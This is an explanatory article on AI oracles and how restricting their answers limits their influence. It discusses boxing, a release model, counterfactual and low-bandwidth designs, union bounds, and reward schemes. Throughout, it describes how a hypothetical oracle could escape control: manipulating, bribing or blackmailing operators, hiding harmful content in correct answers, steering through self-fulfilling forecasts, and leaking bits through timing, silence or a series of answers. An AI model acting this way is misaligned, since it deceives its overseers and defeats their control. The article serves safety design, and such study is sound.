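# Limiting an AI oracle's influence by restricting its answers

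## What an AI oracle is and how its answers affect the world

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system that is only permitted to answer questions. It cannot send messages on its own initiative, spend money, run code on other computers or operate machinery. Its answers affect the world only when a person or another program reads them and acts on them.

The idea of an AI oracle comes from AI safety, the field that tries to keep very capable AI systems from doing harm. A powerful system with the wrong goal and the freedom to act on it could do a lot of damage, and nobody yet knows how to set such a system's goals reliably. Building a machine that only answers questions seems to avoid this problem. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, describe supporters' hope that people could postpone the problem of giving machines acceptable values and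 meanwhile use the oracle to help solve it. They also note a narrower sense of the word, a module that a larger system consults about one subject, such as a computer algebra program that works out integrals. In the safety literature, "oracle" mostly means the general kind, a system at or beyond human ability that answers questions about almost anything.

### The channel that stays open

The obvious precaution is to isolate the machine, which researchers call boxing. A boxed oracle has no network connection or robot arm, only a single output line. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the box is perfect and point out that the oracle's answers still affect the world. A knowledgeable enough oracle might persuade its operators to give it more control by feigning benevolence, or it could bribe or blackmail them. It could also give answers whose side effects lead to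 its release later. Even well-meaning operators are vulnerable, because the oracle could offer them an end to poverty or disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the same point in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), where he wrote that "human beings are not secure systems".

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely this is. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite some informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, the supervisor, to let it out. The oracle players won surprisingly often. But both players were human, so the games are weak evidence of how a real AI system would behave or how careful real operators would be. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that the risk is hard to model, and they deal with the uncertainty by assuming the worst.

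### The release model

Their model is small enough to state whole. The oracle has just received a question and must pick one output from the set

$$\{o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n, e\}.$$

Each output $o_i$ leaves the oracle in its box at the end of the round. The output $e$ is an answer that eventually leads to the oracle's release once somebody reads it. Release brings the highest reward the oracle can get, so $R(e) > R(o_i)$ for every $i$. A reward maximiser picks the output it expects to score highest, so it picks $e$.

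In the model, $e$ need not look like a plea for freedom and could be a sound engineering design with one odd component, or a forecast that leads the operators to buy a faster computer and connect it to the internet. Increasing the oracle's reward for accuracy does not help, because it raises $R(o_i)$ for the good answers, but by assumption none of them reaches $R(e)$.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the usual reason why release would be worth so much to a machine. If a system built to maximise reward gained control of the mechanism that issues its reward, it could give itself the maximum from then on, and would then do best by protecting that arrangement. An oracle might be able to reach that mechanism if released, but not while it is confined to a box.

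The model proves very little about real systems because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions that $e$ exists, that the oracle can find it, and that reward drives the oracle's choice. It is useful for testing designs. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that if a design stops an arbitrarily intelligent oracle from choosing $e$, it should also stop weaker ones.

The most disputed assumption is that an oracle would pursue any goal at all. Proponents of oracles often say that a question-answering machine needs no goals. Yudkowsky replied that answering a hard question well takes a powerful search, in which the system gathers information, chooses methods and picks one answer from a vast number of possible ones, and that a search this powerful is dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take the other side in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They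 distinguish honestly predicting what will follow from an action, which a system can do without preferring any outcome, from choosing predictions in order to bring an outcome about. Yudkowsky's argument establishes that an oracle must search hard for its answers, but not that the search extends to what happens after somebody reads them. Whether it does presumably depends on how the developers train the system. The release model deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that an oracle would pursue a goal.

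### Correct answers can still steer

The simpler rule of checking every answer and acting only on the correct ones catches lies but not every problem, because a question can have several correct answers with very different consequences.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Suppose that announcing a 10% chance makes the chance 10%, because the investors stay away, and announcing 90% makes it 90%. Announcing 80% also makes it 80%, though only precariously. Each number is correct once announced, so a review of many such forecasts would find nothing wrong with the oracle's record. Yet the company's prospects depend on which number the oracle picks, and nothing in the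 founder's question determines which one it should pick.

Each of these forecasts is a self-fulfilling prediction, meaning that it comes true at least partly because somebody announced it. In their work on self-fulfilling prophecies in automated prediction, King and Mertens argue that such predictions deserve criticism even though they are true, and that a run of them should not count in the predictor's favour the way a run of ordinary successes would.

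Worryingly, the scoring rule may not determine which forecast the oracle gives. Under squared error, a common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the stated probability $p$ is correct, the expected penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for both the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.16 for the 80% forecast. An oracle that only minimizes its expected penalty would therefore choose either 10% or 90% over 80%, which leaves the outcome more uncertain. Its choice between 10%, where the company very likely fails, and 90%, where it very likely succeeds, would depend on something other than accuracy.

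Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, observe that an oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones with no people in them, or none in control. The oracle would have this incentive even if it had no wish to escape. One could ask it to choose whichever correct forecast is best for humanity, but then it would need to know and care what that is, and oracles were attractive because they seemed to avoid that requirement.

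Two quantities help distinguish these cases. An oracle's free choice is its freedom to pick among answers that all satisfy the rules, measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of such answers. The founder's oracle can choose among three correct answers, so it has about 1.6 bits of free choice. An oracle's influence is how much outcomes in the world differ depending on which permitted answer it gives. The founder's oracle has a large influence, because its choice of answer can change the chance of success from 10% to 90%.

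An oracle can have many answers to choose from and hardly any influence, or few answers and a lot of influence. It could phrase the boiling point of water in a thousand ways, and the choice would make almost no difference to the world. But if it is asked whether a city should evacuate, a yes or no is only a single bit and may lead a million people to leave.

Influence here means how much outcomes depend on which answer the oracle chooses, which is narrower than having an effect. Heitzig stresses that people consult an oracle in order to be affected by what it tells them, so an oracle whose answers changed nothing would be pointless. He proposes removing the oracle's choice while letting its answers still have an effect. If the rules of a question permit exactly one answer, the oracle's influence is zero, even if the reader learns a lot from the answer and acts on it.

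### Taking away the ability, or taking away the reason

In the release model, designers can either delete $e$ from the set of outputs or leave it there and make it worthless to the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a design of each kind.

Deleting $e$ means fixing in advance the answer list $L$, the set of answers the oracle may give. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle may only pick from a short list, which in the extreme case is "yes" and "no". Similar restrictions include templates, whose fixed fields each take values from a predetermined set, and questions with only one acceptable answer. In all these cases, the oracle cannot give $e$, however strongly it prefers it. The designers must get the list right, because the restriction fails if any entry would lead readers to release the oracle or do something else disastrous. A short list also does not solve the founder's problem.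 Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where naming a possibility can turn it from unlikely to likely.

The other approach changes the oracle's incentives. The simplest version ends the round by switching the oracle off after it answers and before anyone reads the answer, so it can gain nothing from manipulating readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this is safe but totally useless, because the oracle also has no incentive to be right. Their counterfactual oracle fixes this by getting a reward only in rare, randomly chosen rounds, in which an automatic system scores the answer and hides it from all readers. It gets no reward for answers that people read, so it gains no reward by writing $e$, which works only on a reader. This oracle can write at length, but the argument for its safety assumes that it cares only about that reward. If training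 has given it some other aim, it could put $e$ into an answer that somebody will read, which an oracle confined to "yes" and "no" cannot do.

Restricting an oracle to a list of answers can work even if the oracle has bad goals, but this depends on how well the list is chosen. A counterfactual oracle can give detailed answers, but it offers no protection if its designers are wrong about its goals.

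Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles must both care about nothing beyond the current episode, which is one round of question, answer and reward. A counterfactual oracle with longer plans might give up reward today to gain freedom next year. A low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers, might plan across fifty yes-or-no questions and return fifty harmless answers that add up to a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call it crucial that a low-bandwidth oracle's reward stop at the end of each episode. Sarma and Hay list an older precaution with a similar purpose, resetting the oracle after every question. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many ways of training an oracle produce this short-sightedness by default, but they say they know of no way to make it more likely.

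### From boxed superintelligence to disinterested predictors

Heitzig traces the worry about predictions that change what they predict to economists and sociologists who argued, from the 1920s to the 1950s, about whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of a society that would read it. The AI oracle came much later. Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, and by 2008 Yudkowsky was already complaining that people kept reinventing the proposal. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed the existing control methods at length and found considerable challenges even in so narrow a design. Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs followed in 2017. In 2025 Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and answers questions and has no goals of its own. One safeguard they suggest, similar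 to the counterfactual oracle, is to have the system make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues distinguishes this programme from earlier work on oracles, which in their account tried to contain a superintelligence that was already complete. They want to train the system inside the box, so that it is unlikely to form preferences. Under assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are, they prove a bound on the chance that training yields one. For a key part of the data preparation, they give a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

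*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the 2012 judgement that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with its users'. It adds that if anyone builds one oracle, more can probably be built.

Most AI systems in use in 2026 write free text, and many act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A chatbot with no tools fits the definition of an oracle, but its possible answers include every text it can write, so its format restricts it about as little as a format can. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued against the leading companies' turn to general-purpose agents in their 2025 proposal. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, and that they will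 first be used to block harmful actions by other companies' systems.

Anyone who adopts a restricted oracle deliberately gives up abilities that ordinary AI products already have. An oracle limited to "yes" and "no" cannot draft a contract or repair a program. A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it learns only from questions whose answers an automatic system can score without anyone having read them.

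## Measuring how much choice an answer format leaves

Every restriction on an oracle makes it less useful, so designers need a way to measure how much protection the restriction provides. The simplest measure is the number of permitted answers, written $|L|$ for an answer list $L$. Its base-2 logarithm gives the size of the format in bits. A choice between "yes" and "no" is one bit, a list of 32 answers is five bits and a list of 1,024 is ten.

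### Permitted answers, free choice and influence

The oracle may have less freedom than the length of the list suggests. Suppose the reader runs every answer through a checker, a simple trusted program that tests whether the answer is correct, and $N$ of the listed answers would pass. To have its answer accepted, the oracle must choose one of these $N$, which gives it $\log_2 N$ bits of free choice, or none if only one answer would pass. If 8 answers out of 1,024 would pass, the oracle has three bits of free choice in a ten-bit format.

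A strict test can still leave an oracle a lot of free choice. Paul Christiano's 2010 essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* points out that a valid mathematical proof might also contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the machine more influence. A proof checker tests the logic, which does not determine the order of every step or the name of every variable. If a proof has thirty places where either of two wordings is valid, it has $2^{30}$ valid versions, about a billion, so the oracle has thirty bits of free choice. A commenter under the essay described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

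Influence is harder to measure because it depends on how people respond. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a closely related quantity for online platforms. They take a population of $n$ people and the actions open to the platform, and ask how far the platform could move people from where they are now:

$$P = \max_{f} \; \frac{m_1(f) + m_2(f) + \dots + m_n(f)}{n}.$$

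Here $m_i(f)$ is the expected distance that action $f$ would move person $i$, for example the change in the hours of video that person watches. The maximum is the largest average effect of any action. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, where performative power is how much a platform could change traffic by changing its published predictions.

For an oracle, the actions are the permitted answers, and the relevant comparison is between one answer and another:

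$$\text{influence}(L) = \max_{a,b \in L} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}(z_a, z_b)\right],$$

where $z_a$ is the outcome if the oracle gives answer $a$ and readers respond as they normally would, and $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how far apart two outcomes are. If only correct answers can get through, the maximum runs over those alone. For the startup founder's oracle, this comes to 80 percentage points in the company's chance of success. Performative power, by contrast, would also count the effect of an oracle's only permitted answer.

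Hardt and colleagues note that an investigator can estimate performative power without knowing the platform's goals or how it pursues them. The same should hold for oracles. Researchers could show one group of investors the 10% forecast and another the 90% forecast, then compare what the groups do. The difference would be a lower bound on the oracle's performative power, since an answer the researchers did not try might change behavior more.

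Hardt and colleagues also prove that a predictor's performative power limits how much accuracy it can gain by steering people. Low performative power therefore weakens the incentive Rubi and Johannes described for an oracle to make the world more predictable. It does little about an oracle that steers people for some other reason.

### A bound on the chance of a harmful answer

As one general way to build a safe list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length $K$ of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This works if the estimate is right. Designers who are less certain of $K$ can use probabilities.

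Suppose they fix the list before they ask the question. For each answer $a$ on it, let $H_a$ be the event that acting on $a$ would be harmful, and suppose the designers have good reason to put the probability of $H_a$ at no more than $p$. The oracle can cause harm through its answer only if the list contains at least one harmful entry. The probability of that is

$$\Pr\Big[\bigcup_{a \in L} H_a\Big] \le \sum_{a \in L} \Pr[H_a] \le |L| \cdot p.$$

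The first inequality is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. The bound does not depend on the oracle's intelligence, because even an oracle that knows which entries are harmful and always chooses the worst cannot choose a harmful entry if the list has none.

With 32 answers and $p$ equal to 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.32%. Somebody who picked an answer blindly would do harm at most 0.01% of the time, so the oracle's cleverness can multiply that limit by 32 at worst. Each extra bit doubles the bound, and it runs out quickly:

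| What the oracle may return | Permitted answers | Bits | Bound if $p$ is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 | 0.02% |
| One item from a list of 32 | 32 | 5 | 0.32% |
| Two lowercase letters | 676 | 9.4 | 6.8% |
| One item from a list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 10.2% |
| Three lowercase letters | 17,576 | 14.1 | none |
| Twenty items in a row, each from a list of 32 | $2^{100}$ | 100 | none |

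"None" means that $|L| \cdot p$ is greater than 1, so the formula does not rule out harm, though harm may still be unlikely. Most three-letter strings are presumably harmless whatever anybody does with them, but the reason to think so is what we know about the strings, not how many there are. To keep the bound for a list of 1,024 answers below 1%, the designers would need $p$ to be about 1 in 100,000.

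Everything then depends on $p$, which can't be inferred from an oracle's good record. The record covers only answers that the oracle chose to give, while $p$ has to hold for every entry, including one that the oracle is holding back for later. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) makes a similar point about the filters that screen a language model's output. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of uses come from an adversary who gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability $\sigma$, causing a loss of at least $\lambda$. The expected loss per use is then at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however rarely the filter errs on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ is 1 if the oracle itself is hostile.

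A single risky entry can also make a list unsafe. If 31 entries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and the 32nd has a 50% chance, these chances add up to just over 50%.

A short list of answers lets people examine every entry. Amer and colleagues prove that a filter that makes no mistakes always exists when outputs have a maximum length, because only finitely many outputs are then possible. For some rules about what to forbid, though, no algorithm can construct the right filter from the length limit alone. They also describe a filter that passes only the acceptable members of some finite set and blocks everything else, which is equivalent to an answer list. Someone still has to decide which members are acceptable, and a committee could do this in an afternoon for 32 answers but could not do it for $2^{100}$.

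A correctness test can tighten the bound. If passing the test is independent of being harmful, the chance that at least one passing answer is harmful is at most $p$ times the expected number that pass. With 1,024 listed answers, of which eight pass on average, the bound drops from 10.2% to 0.08%. This improvement depends heavily on the independence assumption. Christiano raises the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity, in which case most answers that passed a test for curing cancer would be harmful.

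The last row of the table covers a reader who asks twenty questions, each answered from a list of 32. There are $32^{20} = 2^{100}$ possible transcripts, about $10^{30}$, and any of them might be harmful as a whole. If the designers fix all twenty lists in advance, and each answer is harmful or harmless regardless of the others, they need to count only 640 entries and the bound is 6.4%. But answers that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination, in which case the designers must count whole transcripts.

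### The same bound in data analysis

Statisticians apply this argument to a different problem. An analyst often sets aside part of a dataset, called a holdout set, to test conclusions drawn from the rest. The test is sound if she uses the holdout set once. If she looks at the result, adjusts her hypothesis and tries again, her hypothesis may end up fitting the holdout set only by accident.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, consider a procedure that sees a random dataset $S$ and returns one of $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible outputs. For each fixed output $y$, the chance of drawing a dataset that would make the next step of the analysis go wrong is at most $\beta$. They prove that even when the procedure picks $y$ after seeing the data, the chance that the dataset is bad for the chosen $y$ is at most $|\mathcal{Y}| \cdot \beta$.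 If the output fits into $k$ bits, this is at most $2^k \beta$. The bound above is the same result with the state of the world in place of the dataset and a well-informed oracle in place of the procedure.

Their method also allows more questions without losing the guarantee. Their SparseValidate algorithm gives yes-or-no answers but stops after a set number of "yes" results. Twenty unrestricted yes-or-no answers allow 1,048,576 transcripts, while twenty with at most two "yes" answers allow only 211. If each whole transcript has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that any of the 211 is harmful is at most 2.1%, whereas the same calculation for unrestricted answers gives no useful bound. This would suit an oracle that checks a series of machines for rare faults and almost always answers "no", but it would be of little use when both answers are equally likely.

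Dwork and colleagues warn against replacing the count of possible outputs with mutual information, which measures how much an output reveals on average. An oracle could give a dull default answer nearly every time and, very occasionally, a long, carefully chosen one. The average would be small, but the rare answer could still do the damage. Suppose an event has probability $2^{-100}$ when the output is unrelated to the data. If there are only two possible outputs, and the event has at most that probability for each, the procedure can raise the probability to at most $2^{-99}$. With a limit of one bit of mutual information instead, their formula allows a probability as high as 0.5%.

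The analogy breaks down because the two small probabilities come from different sources. In statistics, $\beta$ follows from the sample size. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of 1,000 independent observations misses the true mean by 0.1 or more is at most $2e^{-20}$, or about 4 in a billion. Allowing twenty yes-or-no answers raises that bound to 0.43%, but with 2,000 observations it would be about one in a hundred billion. An analyst who wants more answers can therefore collect more data to keep the bound low. The oracle's designers have no such formula for $p$, which is a judgement about people, machines and consequences, and collecting more examples of harmless answers may not make it any smaller.

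*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies bit counting to AI agents by placing a gate between a language model and the tools it can call. The gate accepts a declared set $D$ of capabilities, such as reading a file or using the network, and refuses everything else. Refusal counts as an output, so each call carries at most $\log_2(|D|+1)$ bits, and $K$ calls have $(|D|+1)^K$ possible sequences. With ten capabilities and eight calls, that is about 214 million sequences, few enough for a computer to check every one. Checking them all gives a stronger guarantee than a probability bound, but it requires a rule that a program can test, and no program can test whether a sequence of answers would mislead a city council. The count also covers only which capability each call uses, so what the model writes into a file would need a separate count.

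*ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a defence for groups of cooperating AI agents in which a gate passes, compresses or blocks each message. The gate's verdict carries at most $\log_2 3$ bits, about 1.58, but the paper states explicitly that the text the gate forwards after compression is a separate channel and can carry more. Similarly, an oracle that returns "yes" with a paragraph of explanation can convey more than one bit.

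### Few bits can still decide a great deal

The number of bits might seem to limit how far an oracle can steer the world, and a theorem from physics gives this idea some support. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, study a controller that tries to reduce the entropy of a system, meaning the uncertainty about its state, measured in bits. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system. A closed-loop controller looks first. They prove that

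$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C),$$

where each $\Delta H$ is a reduction in entropy and $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the system's initial state $X$ and the controller's state $C$. Each bit the controller learns is worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can either leave it alone or turn it over. If the controller cannot see the coin, neither action makes the result more predictable. If the controller sees the coin, it can always make the coin show heads, using the one bit it has learned to remove one bit of uncertainty.

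The theorem applies to an oracle if we treat its answer as the controller's state. An answer chosen from a list of $|L|$ entries shares at most $\log_2 |L|$ bits with the state of the world. An oracle with 32 permitted answers can therefore reduce uncertainty about the outcome by at most five bits more than the open-loop maximum. That maximum may itself be large. Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines it as the largest reduction any fixed action could achieve from any starting distribution, even one the controller does not face.

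A more serious problem is that entropy measures how many outcomes remain likely, not which ones. The founder's company has the same entropy, about 0.47 bits, whether its chance of success is 10% or 90%. By this measure, the oracle's choice between the two forecasts makes no difference, yet it largely decides whether the company survives. Touchette and Lloyd say that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

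The $|L| \cdot p$ bound also does not make short answers safe by itself. Suppose a dam has a 3% chance of failing in tonight's flood, and its operators ask the oracle whether it will hold. If the oracle answers "yes", the families in the valley will stay at home, and many of them will drown if the dam fails. Counting only drownings, and assuming that a "no" causes none, the bound is 3%, nearly ten times the figure for the list of 32. If the designers also count a needless evacuation as harm, one of the two answers is always harmful, whether the dam holds or fails, so no list can protect the valley from a deceptive oracle.

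The bound is therefore most useful against harms that a listed answer would hardly ever cause, such as a message that persuades someone to release the oracle. It cannot protect readers when a wrong answer is itself the disaster. They then need a reason to believe the oracle, or an independent check. If no answer can cause a loss greater than $S$, the expected loss is at most $|L| \cdot p \cdot S$, so doubling $S$ raises this limit as much as doubling the number of listed answers.

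A bit count limits the oracle's choice only while the answer format stays in place, and some one-bit answers can lead the operators to remove that format. If they ask whether to let the oracle write freely and act on a "yes", its next answer could be any text.

### Silence, errors and timing

An oracle may also have more possible outputs than its designers listed. Suppose it is meant to answer "yes" or "no" but can also return nothing or trigger an error message. Readers can tell these four results apart, so the format has two bits, not one. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank answer in $L$ when they define which questions suit a low-bandwidth oracle, and Metere counts the refusal for the same reason.

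Letting the length vary can add outputs in the same way. If the limit is five binary digits and the oracle must use all five, it has 32 possible messages. If it may stop early, it has 63, counting the empty message, which nearly doubles the bound.

Timing can add far more. If the oracle can reply at any moment within ten minutes and the reader's clock shows seconds, a "yes" or "no" can arrive at 600 distinguishable times, which makes 1,200 possible outputs, or about 10.2 bits. If each output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the bound rises from 0.02% to 12%. A log that records milliseconds would allow 1.2 million outputs. A person may ignore whether the reply took 212 or 213 seconds, but another program that reads the log could respond to the difference.

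Christiano's essay proposes a simple remedy, which is to put a filter between the machine and the reader. The filter accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports the result after exactly ten minutes. It reports only whether the machine produced a valid solution, so silence, a late reply and an invalid solution all result in the same "no". The machine can still withhold a solution, but it cannot convey anything more through the timing of its reply.

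The drawback is that every question takes the full ten minutes, and the reader loses any solution that needs longer. The reporting time must also not depend on anything the oracle does. If an engineer extends the deadline whenever the oracle seems close to an answer, the length of the extension becomes another output.

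## Multiple-choice, single-bit and template answers

If nothing leaks through silence or timing, the reader of a low-bandwidth oracle receives only one entry from the answer list. The design also needs a reward and a rule for when the reward stops. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) calls the same design an "on-policy oracle" and justifies the list by treating the danger as a problem about codes.

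In the puzzle, Alice asks the oracle a question, and Eve, an eavesdropper, hears every answer Alice hears. The oracle knows a secret $K$-bit key and gets the highest possible reward if Eve learns it. The key stands for an argument that would persuade Alice to release the oracle, and Eve stands for Alice once she has heard that argument. If the list of allowed answers has far fewer than $2^K$ entries, Eve cannot learn the whole key from a single answer. A 20-bit key has about a million possible values, and one answer from a list of 32 still leaves Eve with 32,768 possibilities.

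Armstrong prefers a list to a plain length limit because most short strings are gibberish that could never answer Alice's question. But Alice does not know $K$, which Armstrong thinks could be very small if the box is easy to hack, or huge if the oracle has to persuade a crowd of sceptics who each have a veto. The puzzle also treats answers as pieces of code with no meaning of their own, so it leaves out questions like the one about the dam, where believing a false "yes" leads to disaster.

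### What the oracle earns, and when

Alice tells the oracle what she wants mainly through the reward. Armstrong's example is a list of companies on the stock exchange, where the question is which share will do best over the coming year. If $r(o)$ is the final rank of the company the oracle picked, the reward is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}.$$

With 1,000 companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for choosing the best performer, about 0.999 for the runner-up and 0 for the worst. If Alice cares more about finding the winner, she can set the reward to $1/r(o)$ instead, which gives 0.5 for second place and 0.1 for tenth.

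The two reward formulas can lead to different answers. Suppose a dull company is certain to finish 100th, while a risky one has a 20% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of finishing 900th. The first formula gives the dull company an expected reward of 0.90 and the risky one 0.28, so the oracle chooses the dull company. The second gives them 0.01 and 0.20, so it chooses the risky one.

Alice does not have to state the formula, because a skilled oracle could predict how she will hand out the reward. She can therefore ask for things she recognises but cannot define. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. In one of his sample entries, the question is which of the writer's friends will surprise him most in the next two weeks. The oracle picks a name, the writer judges the answer when the two weeks are over, and the oracle loses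 one point if it was wrong. The risk is low because the answer carries only about three bits of information and none of the friends is important to the world.

The episode ends when Alice gives the oracle its reward. If the oracle's objective doesn't include anything after that, it has no reason to leak the 20-bit key five bits at a time, because each partial leak lowers its reward now without gaining it anything later.

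Armstrong also considers an oracle that gives very slight weight to later episodes. He suggests making every deviation lose the oracle more reward, by using a shorter list and asking questions whose best answer is clearly better than the others. The rank formula works poorly here because naming the second-best of 1,000 answers lowers the reward by only 0.001, so even a slight weight on later episodes could change the oracle's answer. A reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other works better, as long as the oracle gives one answer a high probability of being right.

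Confining the reward to one episode also limits what Alice can ask, because she must be able to calculate the reward by the end of the episode. One entrant in *Contest* asked which prison company would have the least reoffending among people released over the next four years, and allowed eight years to measure it. A low-bandwidth oracle earns its reward after people have read its answer, so it would still benefit from being set free during those eight years. Alice could stop after one year and estimate the rest, but the oracle would then choose the company that would get the best estimate, even if another would have less reoffending.

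### When naming an answer changes which answer is best

Since people read the answer before the outcome is known, the answer can alter the outcome. Armstrong calls a question top answer preserving if the best answer stays the best after the oracle gives it. Writing $\phi$ for the case where the oracle gives no answer, the condition is that the same entry $o$ solves both

$$\arg\max_{o \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o) \mid \phi] \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_{o \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o) \mid o].$$

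The left side gives the entry that would score highest if nobody heard an answer, and the right side gives the entry that scores highest when the oracle has named it.

Earthquakes satisfy the condition, because the ground does not respond to forecasts. An entry in *Contest* asks whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area in a given period. "No" earns nothing. "Yes" earns $1/p - 1$ if the earthquake comes and loses 1 if it does not. If the oracle thinks the chance is $q$, "yes" has an expected reward of

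$$q\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) - (1 - q) = \frac{q}{p} - 1,$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $p$. With $p$ at 5%, a correct warning earns 19 points and a false alarm costs one, so the oracle warns whenever it puts the chance above 5%. The readers have put their own view of how many false alarms they will tolerate into a one-bit question.

The answer may still have a large influence, since it may lead people to evacuate a city. The condition means only that an oracle pursuing this reward can do no better than answer correctly. It does not protect against an oracle whose goal is to keep people in the city.

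Shares can easily fail the condition. Suppose the oracle earns 1 for naming the year's best performer. A large company has a 60% chance of coming first if nobody hears an answer and 65% if the oracle names it. For a tiny company, whose price jumps when a few thousand people buy, the figures are 10% and 95%. The oracle therefore names the tiny company, which comes first, and the oracle's record shows a correct forecast. Armstrong's *Contest* suggests that the programmers invest in the chosen company discreetly, which helps if the sums are small, but a pension fund could hardly do this.

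### Comparing the choice with a random one

For most decisions, no one later publishes a ranking of how all the options turned out. If Alice asks the oracle which of a thousand research projects will succeed best and then funds only that one, she has nothing to compare it with. Armstrong proposes funding the oracle's choice and one other project drawn at random from the list. After an agreed period, Alice judges which did better, by any standard she likes, and rewards the oracle if its choice did.

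This gives the oracle the same incentive as the stock market formula. If its choice would rank $r$th among all $|L|$ projects, then $|L| - r$ of the other $|L| - 1$ are worse, so it beats a random rival with probability $(|L| - r)/(|L| - 1)$, which equals the rank reward. Alice pays for two grants instead of a thousand.

The calculation assumes that the oracle's endorsement does not itself help a project. But the endorsed team might attract better staff, or the judges might expect more of it. An entry in *Contest* about overlooked forum comments guards against biased judging by mixing the oracle's choice with a few random comments and not telling the judges which is which.

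Another entrant proposed having the oracle rank a million experiments. A simple program would choose three at random, and people would run them before anyone saw the ranking. Experts would then rank the three results, and the oracle would score only if its order matched theirs. Afterwards the program would reveal the oracle's top ten experiments in random order. This is a good way to keep the ranking from influencing how people run the three experiments, but it gives up the low bandwidth. There are about $2^{178}$ ways to choose ten experiments from a million, compared with about $2^{20}$ ways to choose one.

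Neither precaution stops the oracle from choosing whatever will impress the judges. One entrant, who wanted the oracle to pick the passage of a safety plan most worth three months of study, admitted that the oracle would maximise apparent rather than actual insight.

### Why readers should write the options

An entry on the list can be as long as a film script, because the bit count depends on how many answers the oracle can choose from, not on their length. One entrant in *Contest* proposed commissioning several screenplays to raise support for research on extending human life and asking the oracle to rank them. With five scripts, a full ranking has 120 possible orders, or 6.9 bits, while naming only the best takes 2.3 bits. The same entrant had earlier suggested having an oracle predict the script, but noted that the text might contain subversive messages. Ranking commissioned scripts removed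 that risk, though the film might be less effective.

The protection disappears if an oracle writes the options. A different proposal had three oracles draft treaties and a fourth choose among them. The fourth oracle's choice carries only 1.6 bits, but the diplomats would also read three treaties by oracles whose writing was unrestricted.

A list of answers written by people may well contain something harmful by mistake. But other people have some hope of catching it, because no AI with superhuman knowledge of the readers designed it to get past them.

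A list written by people is also limited by what they know. If every project is hopeless, the rank formula still gives the oracle a reward of 1 for naming the least hopeless, and the reader cannot tell this from a strong recommendation. If the right answer is missing, the oracle picks whichever listed answer will score best. For example, doctors might ask which of 20 diseases a patient has, and reward the oracle according to the diagnosis in the patient's file a year later. If the true disease is not among the 20, the oracle does best by naming the one the doctors are most likely to write down by mistake.

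Adding "none of these" to the list helps if its reward is set sensibly. Suppose the oracle earns 1 if the project it picks succeeds, 0 if the project fails, and 0.3 for answering "none of these". An oracle that maximizes its expected reward will then reject the whole list when even the best project has less than a 30% chance of success. A hostile oracle could also answer "none of these" when the list contains a good project, causing the reader to miss it.

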